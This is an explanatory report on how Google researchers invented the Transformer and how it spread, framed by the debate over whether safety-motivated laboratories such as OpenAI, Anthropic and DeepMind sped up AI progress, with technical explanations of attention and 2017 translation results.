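# The invention and spread of the Transformer outside safety-motivated AI laboratories

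## The question and which laboratories count as safety-motivated

The Transformer is a design for neural networks, the trainable mathematical functions behind most of today's artificial intelligence. Google researchers published it in 2017 as a better way to translate between languages. Other groups soon applied it to nearly every task involving text, and almost all large language models (programs that produce text by predicting it) now use it, including OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Its defining feature is attention, an operation that lets every position in a text draw information directly from other positions.

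The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic thought that advanced AI could do great harm, and gave this as a reason for building it themselves. People who share the worry have argued for years about whether that was a mistake. Oliver Habryka heads Lightcone, an organisation that ran a shared office in Berkeley for people working on existential risks. In a January 2023 message to colleagues, which Lightcone published in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, Habryka argued that ideas about AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend) and the communities around them had played a substantial part in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Habryka was unsure whether a world without the three would be better, but thought the communities had had a "quite large counterfactual effect on AI timelines", meaning that powerful AI would arrive sooner because of them.

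A common reply is that language models would have arrived at about the same time without safety-motivated laboratories, because the central technology came from elsewhere. Google had no safety mission when its researchers designed the Transformer, and universities, companies and volunteers then spread it.

That reply combines three historical claims: that others invented the Transformer, spread it, and scaled it up. Each needs its own evidence. Invention is the easiest to settle, because the 2017 paper names its authors and their employers. Spread is a matter of degree, and depends on who published code, datasets and trained models, and who built on them. Scaling up means training larger versions on more text with more computing power, and this claim needs the most evidence. Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023), in *Who is leading in AI?*, compared companies by their research and their training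 runs, and the largest run they knew of was OpenAI's GPT-4.

Someone can also accept all of the reply on invention and most of the reply on spread, and still think that the safety-motivated laboratories caused very large models to be trained sooner. *The counterfactual quiet AGI timeline*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an imagined history without DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. The Transformer still emerges from work on machine translation, and companies still adopt it because it is easy to run on many chips at once, but nobody trains very large models until years later. The essay is openly fiction, and its author does not present it as evidence.

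### Contribution and counterfactual

Suppose a woman wakes her husband at seven every morning, and his phone alarm is set for five past. The counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if she had been away, is that he would have slept five minutes longer. His getting up is overdetermined, meaning that it has enough separate causes that removing any one would change the outcome, or its timing, very little. She is still the one who wakes him every day, so her share of the waking is 100%, but her effect on when he gets up is five minutes. If the phone were broken, her share would still be 100%, but her effect might be two hours.

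A list of who invented, published or trained what shows each group's share of the work. To learn what effect a group had, one must also ask how close other groups were to doing the same work, whether they had the money, and whether they wanted to spend it.

To measure shares, Cottier and colleagues recorded which techniques each of the ten largest publicly documented language models of mid-2023 had adopted and which company had introduced them. Techniques from OpenAI appeared roughly a third as often as techniques from Google, excluding DeepMind. OpenAI's effect on the pace of progress could still have been more or less than a third of Google's. Several groups may have been about to find what Google found, and one of OpenAI's contributions may have been something nobody else would have funded. The tally also leaves out other kinds of influence, such as when one company's success persuades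 its rivals to spend more.

In an October 2022 message quoted in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, Habryka observed that people concerned about AI risk had made a very substantial fraction of the progress towards human-level AI, and took this as a sign that they had a substantial counterfactual impact. The reply that Google wrote the Transformer paper relies on the reverse inference, from a small share of the progress to a small effect. Neither inference is safe without checking who else was ready to do the same work.

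It also matters which causes one removes together. If the woman also sets her husband's phone each night, then taking her away removes both causes, and he sleeps until noon. The laboratories are linked in a similar way. Elon Musk, who co-chaired OpenAI at its start, saw it as a counterweight to Google's power in AI, according to Fortune (2023), and Google had bought DeepMind the year before OpenAI was founded. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. A history without DeepMind might therefore lack OpenAI, and a history without OpenAI would almost certainly lack Anthropic, at least in its present form. Removing the laboratories one at a time could make each look dispensable when the group as a whole was not.

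### Which laboratories count

In this report, a laboratory is safety-motivated if its founders said when they started it that reducing the dangers of advanced AI was a main reason for doing so. Later conduct does not affect the classification, because the charge is that worry about AI led to the creation of these companies.

OpenAI counts as safety-motivated, though its first public statement contains less about safety than its reputation suggests. Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and their colleagues announced it on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit with $1 billion in pledges. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks, reprinted the text the same day in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015). Most of it concerns benefit to humanity, freedom from shareholders and open publication. It mentions danger in a remark that human-level AI could damage society if people built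 or used it incorrectly, and in the wish that AI be as widely distributed "as is possible safely". The copy now on OpenAI's website (OpenAI, 2015) lacks the word "safely", but MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015), published a day after the launch, quotes the sentence from OpenAI's site with the word included. Reporters could also draw on Musk's views, and Nonprofit Quarterly's coverage of the launch (2015) included his description of AI as arguably the "biggest existential threat" to mankind.

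OpenAI's 2018 charter is much more explicit. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and committed OpenAI to the research needed to make such systems safe. OpenAI feared that the last stage of development would become a race with no time for precautions. It promised to stop competing with another project and start assisting it if that project shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

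In its charter, OpenAI also held that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. Concern about danger thus became an argument for building the most capable systems, the mechanism critics such as Habryka complain of.

OpenAI has since moved away from some of this language. Euronews (2026) reported in April 2026 that the company would no longer step aside for a safety-minded competitor. Gioino (2026) reported in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that the company dropped "safely" from its mission when it restructured into a for-profit business. Neither change affects how to classify OpenAI, which opened in 2015.

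Anthropic is the clearest case of a safety-motivated laboratory. It dates its founding to the beginning of 2021, and its seven founders had all worked at OpenAI. Several former employees told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the group left mainly because it thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly and could not be trusted with such powerful technology. Some of them said that personal conflict between Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Dario Amodei, who led the departing group with his sister Daniela, also played a part. When Anthropic (2021) announced its first large investment, $124 million, it described itself as an "AI safety and research company" and promised AI systems that people could steer and interpret. Its founders had already done a good deal of the work on scaling, and the same announcement lists GPT-3 and scaling laws (formulas that predict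 how a model improves with size) alongside safety work in the team's earlier research.

Many people in the AI safety movement now reject Anthropic's description of itself. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, signed a public statement on the eve of the company's stock market launch in November 2026. The Center's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) quotes the statement's charge that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". This criticism is about Anthropic's conduct, and it seems to assume that the company was founded with safety as its aim.

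DeepMind is the disputed case. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in London in 2010, and Google acquired it in 2014. Legg told an interviewer in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century, and Habryka groups DeepMind with OpenAI and Anthropic. But DeepMind has no founding text like OpenAI's charter, and its best-known slogan, to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else, expressed a scientific ambition. Google has also funded it for most of its existence. Cottier and colleagues counted it separately from Google in their figures because it long had significant operational independence. That is a good reason to treat it as a separate laboratory, but it does not establish whether the laboratory existed for the sake of safety.

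There are therefore two counts of safety-motivated laboratories, a narrow one that includes OpenAI and Anthropic and a broad one that adds DeepMind. The choice between them can reverse a finding. When OpenAI caught up with the largest training runs of its day, it had to match the one DeepMind had used for AlphaGo, its program for the board game Go. Until then, the leader was an ordinary technology company under the narrow count but a safety-motivated laboratory under the broad one. The broad count is also less clear after 2023, when Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, to form Google DeepMind.

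All other organisations fall outside both counts. Google Brain and Google Research belonged to a company that wanted better search, translation and advertising. Microsoft sells software and cloud computing, Nvidia makes the chips on which most networks train, Meta runs social networks, and Baidu runs a Chinese search engine. Universities exist to teach and publish. Several of these organisations employ people to make AI less harmful, but none was founded for that purpose. The groups are not cleanly separated, since Microsoft became OpenAI's partner in 2019 and, as Cottier and colleagues note, helped it scale quickly.

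People also move between the categories. Dario Amodei worked at Baidu and then at Google Brain before joining OpenAI in 2016. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early and influential list of research problems in the field, had three authors at Google Brain, including Amodei. A count by organisation credits the work that researchers like these did at Google to Google, so it probably understates the role of safety-minded individuals.

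### The basic terms

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token of a text, given the tokens so far. Tokens are common words, fragments of rarer words, and punctuation marks. To generate text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

The network computes the probabilities through a long chain of additions and multiplications. The adjustable numbers in that chain are its parameters, and a network's size is usually measured by how many it has. GPT-3 has 175 billion. Training sets the parameters by starting from random values, running the network on real text, measuring how badly it predicted each token, and shifting every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The usual error for one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually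 came next. The error is about 0.69 if that probability was one half, and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 took 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and Anthropic's Claude 2 took 4 × 10<sup>24</sup>. A computer performing a trillion operations a second would need more than 600,000 years to train GPT-4, which is why developers spread the work over thousands of chips and why most universities cannot afford it.

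Developers usually train a model in two stages. Pre-training uses a very large body of ordinary text, which nobody has to label because the right answer to each prediction is already in the text. Fine-tuning continues from the pre-trained parameters on a smaller set of examples for a particular task, such as film reviews that people have marked as favourable or not. Pre-training is expensive, but if one organisation pays for it and publishes the parameters, thousands of others can fine-tune them cheaply. Much of the Transformer's spread happened this way.

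An encoder processes a whole text at once, so what it computes for each word can depend on the words before and after it. This suits tasks such as sorting documents or matching a question to a passage. A decoder produces text one token at a time, using only what came before. Google's 2017 Transformer used an encoder to process the sentence to be translated and a decoder to write the translation. Google's BERT later kept only the encoder, and OpenAI's GPT models only the decoder.

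## How Google arrived at the Transformer, 2014 to 2017

### Translation with recurrent networks

In the early 2010s most translation software was phrase-based. It matched short phrases against tables of known translations and joined the results, using many components that engineers tuned separately. In 2014 several groups tried to replace these systems with a single neural network trained on pairs of sentences. *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) described one of the first such networks to compete with phrase-based systems. All three researchers worked at Google, and Sutskever left the following year to help found OpenAI.

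Their design used recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and keep a list of numbers, the hidden state, as a memory of the text so far. At each word, the network computes a new state h<sub>t</sub> = f(h<sub>t−1</sub>, x<sub>t</sub>) from the previous state h<sub>t−1</sub> and the current word x<sub>t</sub>, where f is the calculation the network has learned. Plain recurrent networks are hard to train on long texts. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, eases the problem with gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of the old memory to keep, how much of the new word to add and how much of the result to pass on.

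Sutskever and colleagues used one LSTM as an encoder and another as a decoder. The encoder read an English sentence and ended with a state of 8,000 numbers. Starting from that state, the decoder wrote the French sentence word by word. They tested the method on the English-to-French task of WMT 2014, a public translation contest whose data became a standard benchmark. Five of these encoder-decoder pairs working together scored 34.8 on BLEU, against 33.3 for a phrase-based system. BLEU runs from 0 to 100 and measures how far a translation shares short sequences of words with a human one.

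A single network's score rose sharply, from 25.9 to 30.6, when the researchers fed it English sentences backwards. They had no complete explanation, but they thought reversal helped because it put the first English words just before the first French ones, making them easier to link in training.

Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, proposed a more thorough remedy in the same month. Bahdanau was at Jacobs University Bremen, and Cho and Bengio were at the Université de Montréal. They suspected that the fixed-length vector (a list of numbers) was a bottleneck, since a sentence of sixty words had to fit into the same space as a sentence of six. Their encoder kept a separate vector for every word of the source sentence. Before the decoder wrote each new word, a small network scored every source vector against the decoder's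 current state. The model turned the scores into positive weights that add up to one and gave the decoder the weighted average of the source vectors, a method called attention. The scoring network was trained together with the rest of the model, so nobody had to label which French word corresponded to which English word.

When Bahdanau and colleagues trained both designs on sentences of up to 50 words, the network with attention scored 26.8 and the one without it scored 17.8. The ordinary network's translations got much worse as sentences grew longer, while the attention network's showed no decline even at 50 words or more. The weights also made sense to a human reader. When the network translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", it put most weight on "Area" as it wrote "zone", then worked backwards through the English adjectives. Sutskever and colleagues called Bahdanau's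 method an "elegant variant" of a mechanism that Alex Graves had introduced earlier.

Google soon combined LSTMs and attention in a product. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) described a network, GNMT, with eight LSTM layers in the encoder and eight in the decoder. When people compared translations of simple, isolated sentences, GNMT made on average 60% fewer errors than Google's phrase-based system. However, it took a lot of computation to train, and the need to use many chips at once limited its design. Wu and colleagues put each layer on its own chip, so that a layer could start on the first word as soon as the layer below had finished with it. A layer that reads right to left reaches the first word last, so the layer above has to wait for it to go through the whole sentence. For this reason, they let only the bottom encoder layer read in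 both directions. They calculated that if every encoder layer did so, they could use only two chips at a time.

### The near neighbours

By then, researchers at several institutions were working on the two weaknesses of recurrent networks, poor memory and slowness. Between them they published most of the parts that Google later combined.

*End-To-End Memory Networks* (2015), by Sukhbaatar at New York University and Szlam and two others at Facebook AI Research, described a network that answered questions about short stories, such as where an apple is after Sam has picked it up, walked to another room and dropped it. The network stored each sentence as two vectors, one to match against the question and one to read out. The Transformer's designers would later call these a key and a value. The network compared the question with every stored sentence, averaged the read-out vectors with more weight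 on better matches, added the result to the question and repeated the search. On questions that needed two facts from the story, the error rate was 62% with one round of searching and about 16% with two. An earlier version, by Jason Weston and others, picked out a single memory at each step and needed training data that marked the relevant sentences, but averaging made such data unnecessary.

Attention could also work within a single text, where it became known as self-attention. At the University of Edinburgh, Cheng, Dong and Lapata (2016) added it to an LSTM in *Long Short-Term Memory-Networks for Machine Reading*. For each new word, their network computed a weighted summary of its states at all the earlier words and used that instead of only the most recent state. It predicted text better than an ordinary LSTM of the same size. It still read from left to right because Cheng and colleagues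 wanted to model the way people read.

A group at Google dropped the recurrent network altogether for a task much easier than translation. In *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference*, Parikh, Täckström and colleagues (2016) wanted to predict whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They reasoned that a program can often tell by matching up words. If Bob cannot sleep because of thunder and lightning, then "Bob is awake" follows, and "It is sunny outside" contradicts this. Their network compared every word of one sentence with every word of the other, without an LSTM. It equalled the best earlier result, 86.3% correct, with 382,000 parameters where the previous best had 3.4 million, and reached 86.8% when they added self-attention. The basic version ignored word order, and the network only sorted sentence pairs into three classes, without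 writing any text. One of the four researchers, Jakob Uszkoreit, later started the Transformer project.

Other groups tried to reduce the slowness with convolutions, layers in which each position draws on a fixed window of neighbours. The network can compute all positions at the same time, and stacking layers widens the window. *Neural Machine Translation in Linear Time* (Kalchbrenner, Espeholt and colleagues, October 2016) presented ByteNet, a translation network from DeepMind. Its windows had gaps that doubled from layer to layer, so its reach grew quickly with depth. Like the Transformer, it had masks to hide later words from the decoder, residual connections (which add a layer's input back to its output) and layer normalisation (which rescales the numbers in a vector), but it had no attention. Working letter by letter, it scored 23.75 from English to German. Google's recurrent system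 scored lower when it also worked with letters, but reached 24.6 with fragments of words.

The same month, Kaiser and Bengio (2016), in *Can Active Memory Replace Attention?*, tried another convolutional design at Google Brain. It scored 29.6 on English-to-French translation, against 26.4 for a recurrent network with attention of about the same size, though larger recurrent systems scored far higher than both. They also identified a fault in attention as then used. To add two numbers written one after the other, a network must draw on a digit from each at the same time, but a single set of weights tends to concentrate on one position. Two sets of weights would solve the problem. Łukasz Kaiser, too, later co-wrote the Transformer paper.

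The design closest to the Transformer came from Facebook in May 2017, about a month earlier. Gehring, Auli and colleagues (2017), in *Convolutional Sequence to Sequence Learning*, used convolutions in both encoder and decoder, added a vector for each word's position, and put attention in every decoder layer. They computed attention scores with dot products, as the Transformer does. Using attention in five decoder layers instead of one slowed training by only 4%. Their network, ConvS2S, beat Google's recurrent system, GNMT, at translating English into both German and French. Its largest version took 37 days to train on eight graphics processors (GPUs). By the Facebook team's count, this was half the GPU time of GNMT's basic model, which took six days on 96 GPUs.

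Gehring and colleagues still relied on convolutions to combine information within each sentence, so each decoder position could draw directly on only about 25 words of the output. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) believed that the network they described in *Attention Is All You Need* was the first to translate or write text using attention as its only way of moving information between words.

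DeepMind's ByteNet is the only one of these papers from a laboratory that the broad count includes as safety-motivated. It influenced the Transformer paper, which compares its design with ByteNet's and thanks Nal Kalchbrenner, ByteNet's lead author, for comments and inspiration. OpenAI contributed nothing to these papers, although several built on Sutskever's work at Google.

### How the Transformer works

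The Transformer first replaces each token with a vector of 512 numbers learned during training. Its layers then update these vectors in turn, so that the vector for an ambiguous word such as "bank" comes to reflect the sentence around it.

Attention does most of that work. From each token's vector the network makes three more, the query, the key and the value, by multiplying the vector by three grids of parameters. To revise one token, the program compares its query with the key of every token, including its own. The closer the match, the more weight that token gets. The new vector is the average of all the values with those weights. Vaswani and colleagues wrote the whole operation as one formula:

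Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QK<sup>T</sup> / √d<sub>k</sub>) V

Q, K and V are grids that hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, one token to a row. QK<sup>T</sup> is the grid of scores between every query and every key. Each score is a dot product, found by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. d<sub>k</sub> is the number of entries in a key. Softmax turns a row of scores into positive weights that sum to one by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total.

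In an example with invented numbers, each word in the phrase "the river bank" has a key with four entries and a value with two, and the query for "bank" is (2, 0, 1, 1).

| Token | Key | Dot product with query | Divided by √4 | e to that power | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | (0, 0) |
| river | (1, 0, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | (10, 0) |
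| bank | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | (4, 4) |

The new vector for "bank" is 0.090 × (0, 0) + 0.665 × (10, 0) + 0.245 × (4, 4), or about (7.6, 1.0). Suppose the first entry of a value represents water and the second represents money, although the entries in a real network have no such tidy meanings. The value for "bank" was evenly split between the two, but in the new vector the water entry is much larger because most of the weight went to "river".

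Dividing by √d<sub>k</sub> keeps the weights from becoming too lopsided. Without it, "river" would have received a weight of 0.867, and the effect is much stronger with long keys. If the entries of queries and keys vary independently around zero with a variance of 1, their dot product has a variance of d<sub>k</sub>, so with the 64 entries of the real model the scores would typically lie about 8 from zero. Softmax would then give nearly all the weight to one token. Small changes to the parameters would hardly alter the output, so training would have little information about how to adjust them. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that this was why unscaled dot products had done badly with long keys.

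Each attention layer runs eight of these calculations, called heads, side by side, each with its own queries, keys and values of 64 entries. The program joins the eight results into a vector of 512 numbers and multiplies it by one more grid of parameters. A single head has to average everything into one result, much as in Kaiser and Bengio's example of adding two numbers, while several heads can draw on different words for different reasons. Because each head is small, eight take about as much computation as one large one. The model scored 25.8 on a German test set with eight heads, 24.9 with one and 25.4 with thirty-two. In plots of a trained model's attention weights, some heads linked "making" to the distant words "more difficult", which complete the phrase, and others linked "its" to the noun it stood for.

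Nothing in the calculation so far depends on word order. If the phrase were "bank the river", the keys, weights and result for "bank" would be the same. The Transformer therefore adds a position signal to each token's vector at the start, made from sine and cosine waves of different lengths:

PE(pos, 2i) = sin(pos / 10000<sup>2i/512</sup>), PE(pos, 2i+1) = cos(pos / 10000<sup>2i/512</sup>)

Here pos is the token's place in the sentence and i picks out a pair of entries in the vector. The fast waves distinguish neighbouring words and the slow ones distinguish distant parts of a text. Position vectors that the network learned, as in Facebook's design, scored almost the same, 25.7 against 25.8 for the waves. "Attention Is All You Need" uses waves because they might carry over to sentences longer than any in the training data.

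After attention, each vector passes separately through a feed-forward network, which expands it from 512 numbers to 2,048, replaces the negative ones with zero, and shrinks it back to 512. The calculation is the same at every position. Attention brings information to a position from other positions, and the feed-forward network then processes it. The feed-forward network holds about two thirds of the parameters in an encoder layer, calculated from the sizes in the paper.

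The Transformer has a residual connection around both the attention step and the feed-forward step, which adds the step's input to its output to give x + Sublayer(x). It then applies layer normalisation to the sum. With the residual connection, each step only has to learn what to change in its input, which makes deep stacks easier to train. Wu and colleagues had earlier found that LSTMs without residual connections worked well up to about four layers and very poorly beyond eight.

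The encoder has six such layers. The decoder also has six, with two differences. A mask sets the scores for later positions to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero, so the network cannot use the words it is supposed to predict. In "the river bank", the token "river" could draw on "the" and on itself but not on "bank". Each decoder layer also has another attention step, in which the queries come from the decoder and the keys and values from the encoder's output. This step connects the translation with the original, as attention did in the model by Bahdanau and colleagues. A final softmax converts the decoder's last vector into a probability for each token in the vocabulary.

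### Why removing recurrence speeds up training

A recurrent network has to process a sentence in order. The derivation in *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) shows that the state at each word depends on the state at the previous word, and that the same constraint applies when training runs the calculation in reverse to find out how to adjust the parameters. A fifty-word sentence therefore needs fifty consecutive steps, however many processors are available. GPUs are fast because they do thousands of multiplications at once, and most of that capacity goes unused here.

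A Transformer layer processes all positions in parallel. A single matrix multiplication produces all nine attention scores among the words of "the river bank", or all 2,500 for a fifty-word sentence. The layers still have to run in order, but each stack has six of them regardless of sentence length.

The decoder benefits in the same way during training. The training data already contains the correct translation, so the program can supply all its words at once, hide the later ones with the mask, and have the network predict every word at the same time. When the trained model translates a new sentence, it has no correct translation to use and must produce one token after another. Vaswani and colleagues listed making generation less sequential among their aims for future work.

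Programmers could already keep a GPU busy with a recurrent network by processing many sentences together, but this took up memory, as Noam Shazeer, another of the paper's authors, explained in The Batch's interview *AI Transformed*. Modern chips do arithmetic much faster than they move data. When a chip multiplies one vector by a grid of parameters, it spends 99% of the time reading the grid, so it must process many examples at once to make the reading worthwhile. Those examples fill the memory, which limits the size of the network and the length of the texts. A Transformer can reuse the grid for every word of a sentence at once.

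The convolutional networks from DeepMind and Facebook had this advantage too, but they needed more steps than the Transformer to connect distant words. Earlier research had found that long chains of steps make such connections harder to learn. *Transformer*, Google's public announcement of the design (Uszkoreit, 2017), gave the example "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river". A recurrent network reaches "river" only after processing every word in between. In a convolutional network, the number of steps grows in proportion to the distance between the words in Facebook's design and logarithmically in DeepMind's. A Transformer can connect the two words in one step, and Uszkoreit reported that the English-to-French model did so.

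The drawback is that attention compares every pair of positions, so its work grows quickly with the length of the text. For a text of n tokens and vectors of d numbers, the work grows as n² × d in an attention layer and as n × d² in a recurrent layer. With 50 tokens and vectors of 512 numbers, attention needs about 1.3 million operations and recurrence about 13 million, and attention is also easier to run in parallel. The two are equal at 512 tokens, and at 10,000 tokens attention needs about twenty times as many operations. Machine translation mostly deals with single sentences, so the Google researchers could leave this problem for later.

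### The 2017 results

Vaswani and colleagues trained a base model with 65 million parameters and a big one with 213 million. Each trained on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 GPUs, the base model for 12 hours and the big one for 3.5 days. They used the standard WMT 2014 datasets, with about 4.5 million sentence pairs for German and 36 million for French. The table gives the paper's figures for translation from English, with training compute in FLOP. An ensemble combines the predictions of several separately trained networks.

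| Model | German BLEU | French BLEU | FLOP, German | FLOP, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteNet (DeepMind, convolutional) | 23.75 | – | – | – |
| GNMT (Google, recurrent) | 24.6 | 39.92 | 2.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 1.4 × 10<sup>20</sup> |
| ConvS2S (Facebook, convolutional) | 25.16 | 40.46 | 9.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 1.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> |
| Mixture of experts (Google, recurrent) | 26.03 | 40.56 | 2.0 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 1.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> |
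| GNMT ensemble | 26.30 | 41.16 | 1.8 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 1.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> |
| ConvS2S ensemble | 26.36 | 41.29 | 7.7 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 1.2 × 10<sup>21</sup> |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 3.3 × 10<sup>18</sup> |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 2.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> |

The German result is more striking. The base model beat every earlier system, including ensembles, with about a third of the compute used by the least compute-intensive one. The big model scored two points above the best ensemble. It took as much compute as a single GNMT and more than twice as much as a single ConvS2S, so it saved compute only relative to the ensembles.

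In French, the base model scored 38.1, well behind its rivals. The big model scored 41.8 (the paper's running text has 41.0, which would put it below both ensembles) and used a fifth to a sixth of the compute of the best single models. Across both languages, the Transformer clearly needed less compute to reach a given quality, and its lead in quality was large in German and small in French.

The compute figures in "Attention Is All You Need" are rough. The paper multiplied training time by the number of GPUs and by an estimate of each chip's sustained speed, which for the base model means 12 hours × 8 GPUs × 9.5 trillion operations a second. It did the same for the rival systems, with slower speeds for older chips. The figures therefore compare chip time, which is what a laboratory pays for, and they overstate the arithmetic done by a network that left its chips idle.

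Vaswani and colleagues took their rivals' scores from the rivals' own papers. They did not train an LSTM with their own data preparation and settings, and some of those settings mattered. Without dropout, a technique that randomly blanks out some numbers during training so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them, the base model's score fell from 25.8 to 24.6 on the German test set they used for tuning. Other researchers later studied how much of the Transformer's lead came from its design and how much from good tuning.

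"Attention Is All You Need" also tested the Transformer on a task other than translation, working out the grammatical structure of English sentences. With only 40,000 training sentences and little tuning, a four-layer Transformer scored 91.3 on the standard measure, compared with 88.3 for an earlier recurrent network of the same general kind and 91.7 for the best specialised system.

Google trained the big Transformer on a machine that a university department could have bought in 2017. By Cottier and colleagues' estimate, training GPT-4 took almost a million times as much compute.

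### The eight authors and what they wanted

A footnote on the first page of "Attention Is All You Need" lists what each of the eight authors did. It describes them as equal contributors, named in random order. The footnote is the best evidence of who did what because it dates from the paper's publication, while the authors gave their longer accounts years later, when the paper was famous. Those accounts agree with the footnote on the main points.

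Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrent networks with self-attention and started the effort to test the idea. By his later account, he began thinking along these lines around 2014, and the 2016 paper with Parikh was the first real trial. His co-authors on it were satisfied with a method they could use in Google's products, but he wanted to try harder tasks. One person he persuaded was Illia Polosukhin, whose team answered questions typed into Google search and had only milliseconds to respond, so it needed a method that took little compute. Ashish Vaswani, a machine translation specialist at Google Brain, joined them. According to the Financial Times' *Transformers the Google scientists who pioneered an AI revolution*, Vaswani and Uszkoreit were discussing in a hallway in early 2017 how the idea might improve machine translation. Vaswani and Polosukhin designed and built the first Transformer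 models, and Polosukhin left Google to start a company before the Transformer paper was finished.

Niki Parmar built, tuned and tested "countless" variants of the model, according to the footnote. Llion Jones wrote the first version of the code, tried other variants, and produced the pictures of attention weights. Both worked at Google Research. Kaiser worked at Google Brain, where Aidan Gomez, a University of Toronto undergraduate, was his intern. Kaiser and Gomez had their own project on faster alternatives to recurrent networks, and the two teams merged. The pair wrote much of Tensor2Tensor, a code library that replaced Jones's and, according to the footnote, greatly sped up the research.

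At that stage, Uszkoreit has recalled, the model was about as good as the best alternatives to LSTMs but no better than LSTMs. Shazeer's arrival changed that. He had been at Google since 2000 and had worked on the recurrent mixture-of-experts model that was among the Transformer's strongest rivals. He told The Batch that he overheard colleagues in a hallway talking about replacing LSTMs with attention, and agreed at once. He wrote his own version of the code. The footnote credits him with the scaling by √d<sub>k</sub>, the multiple heads and the parameter-free position signal, three of the main features that distinguish the Transformer from similar models.

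According to NVIDIA's account of a 2024 conference session, Jones said the team also removed parts of the model to see how much worse it would get, and was surprised when it got better. Jones has also said that he suggested the paper's title, after the Beatles song "All You Need Is Love". The conference deadline was 19 May 2017, and Parmar has recalled that the last French results came in about five minutes before the team submitted.

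The team's aims are fairly clear from what it published in 2017. "Attention Is All You Need" lists better translation, more parallel computation and much shorter training in its abstract. Uszkoreit's announcement gives the same reasons and adds that the design was a much better fit for modern chips. Neither mentions risk from advanced AI, and none of the eight authors worked for OpenAI or DeepMind at the time. The nearest link is personal, since Kaiser had designed an earlier network, the Neural GPU, with Sutskever.

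Some of them hoped for much more than translation. Gomez said at the 2024 session that the team wanted to handle every type of data from the start and chose a general name for that reason. The paper ends with plans to apply the design to images, audio and video. Shazeer was already interested in large language models. Kaiser has recalled that, around the time of publication, Shazeer proposed to Google's executives that they replace the entire search index with one huge Transformer. Even Kaiser thought the idea ridiculous. In 2017 the company was not yet backing work on very large models.

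Google filed provisional patents on the work, as large technology companies usually do, but it also published the design in enough detail for others to rebuild the model. The paper's conclusion links to the code. When Uszkoreit announced the Transformer to a wider public on 31 August 2017, Tensor2Tensor was already open source, and he told readers they could download it and train their own models for translation and parsing with a few commands.

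## The first pre-trained Transformers: GPT and BERT, 2018

Google released the Transformer's code in June 2017, the same month as the paper. The Transformer was designed for translation, but researchers soon adapted it to learn from ordinary text and then perform a wide range of language tasks. OpenAI's GPT, released in June 2018, was the first prominent model of this kind, and Google's BERT followed in October.

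### Tensor2Tensor and a Transformer without an encoder

Kaiser (2017), in *Accelerating Deep Learning Research with the Tensor2Tensor Library*, reported that a small Transformer scored 24.9 on English-to-German translation after one day on a single GPU, slightly better than GNMT after a day on 96 GPUs. This was the most useful result in the code release for researchers with little money.

Tensor2Tensor also came with settings that take a newcomer weeks to find, such as how fast to adjust the parameters at each stage of training and how to group sentences of similar length. It included standard datasets, and a researcher could replace the body of a model while keeping everything else. Kaiser's team needed only a few days to adapt the Transformer to parsing English sentences.

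The Tensor2Tensor library had many contributors outside Google by March 2018, according to Vaswani, Bengio and colleagues in *Tensor2Tensor for Neural Machine Translation*. *Exploring Benefits of Transfer Learning in Neural Machine Translation*, a 2020 thesis, used a recurrent network in another toolkit for its early experiments and Tensor2Tensor for most of the later ones. Google Brain has since retired the library in favour of a successor, Trax.

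In January 2018 a Google Brain team that included Kaiser and Shazeer used the library to build a Transformer with no encoder. In *Generating Wikipedia by Summarizing Long Sequences*, Liu, Saleh and colleagues (2018) set out to generate the opening section of a Wikipedia article from the pages it cites and from web search results. For a typical article the search results alone ran to about 49,000 words, so a simple method first picked out the paragraphs that best matched the article's title, and a neural network wrote the text from those. The ordinary Transformer performed best with 500 to 1,000 tokens of source material and could not learn at all with 2,000.

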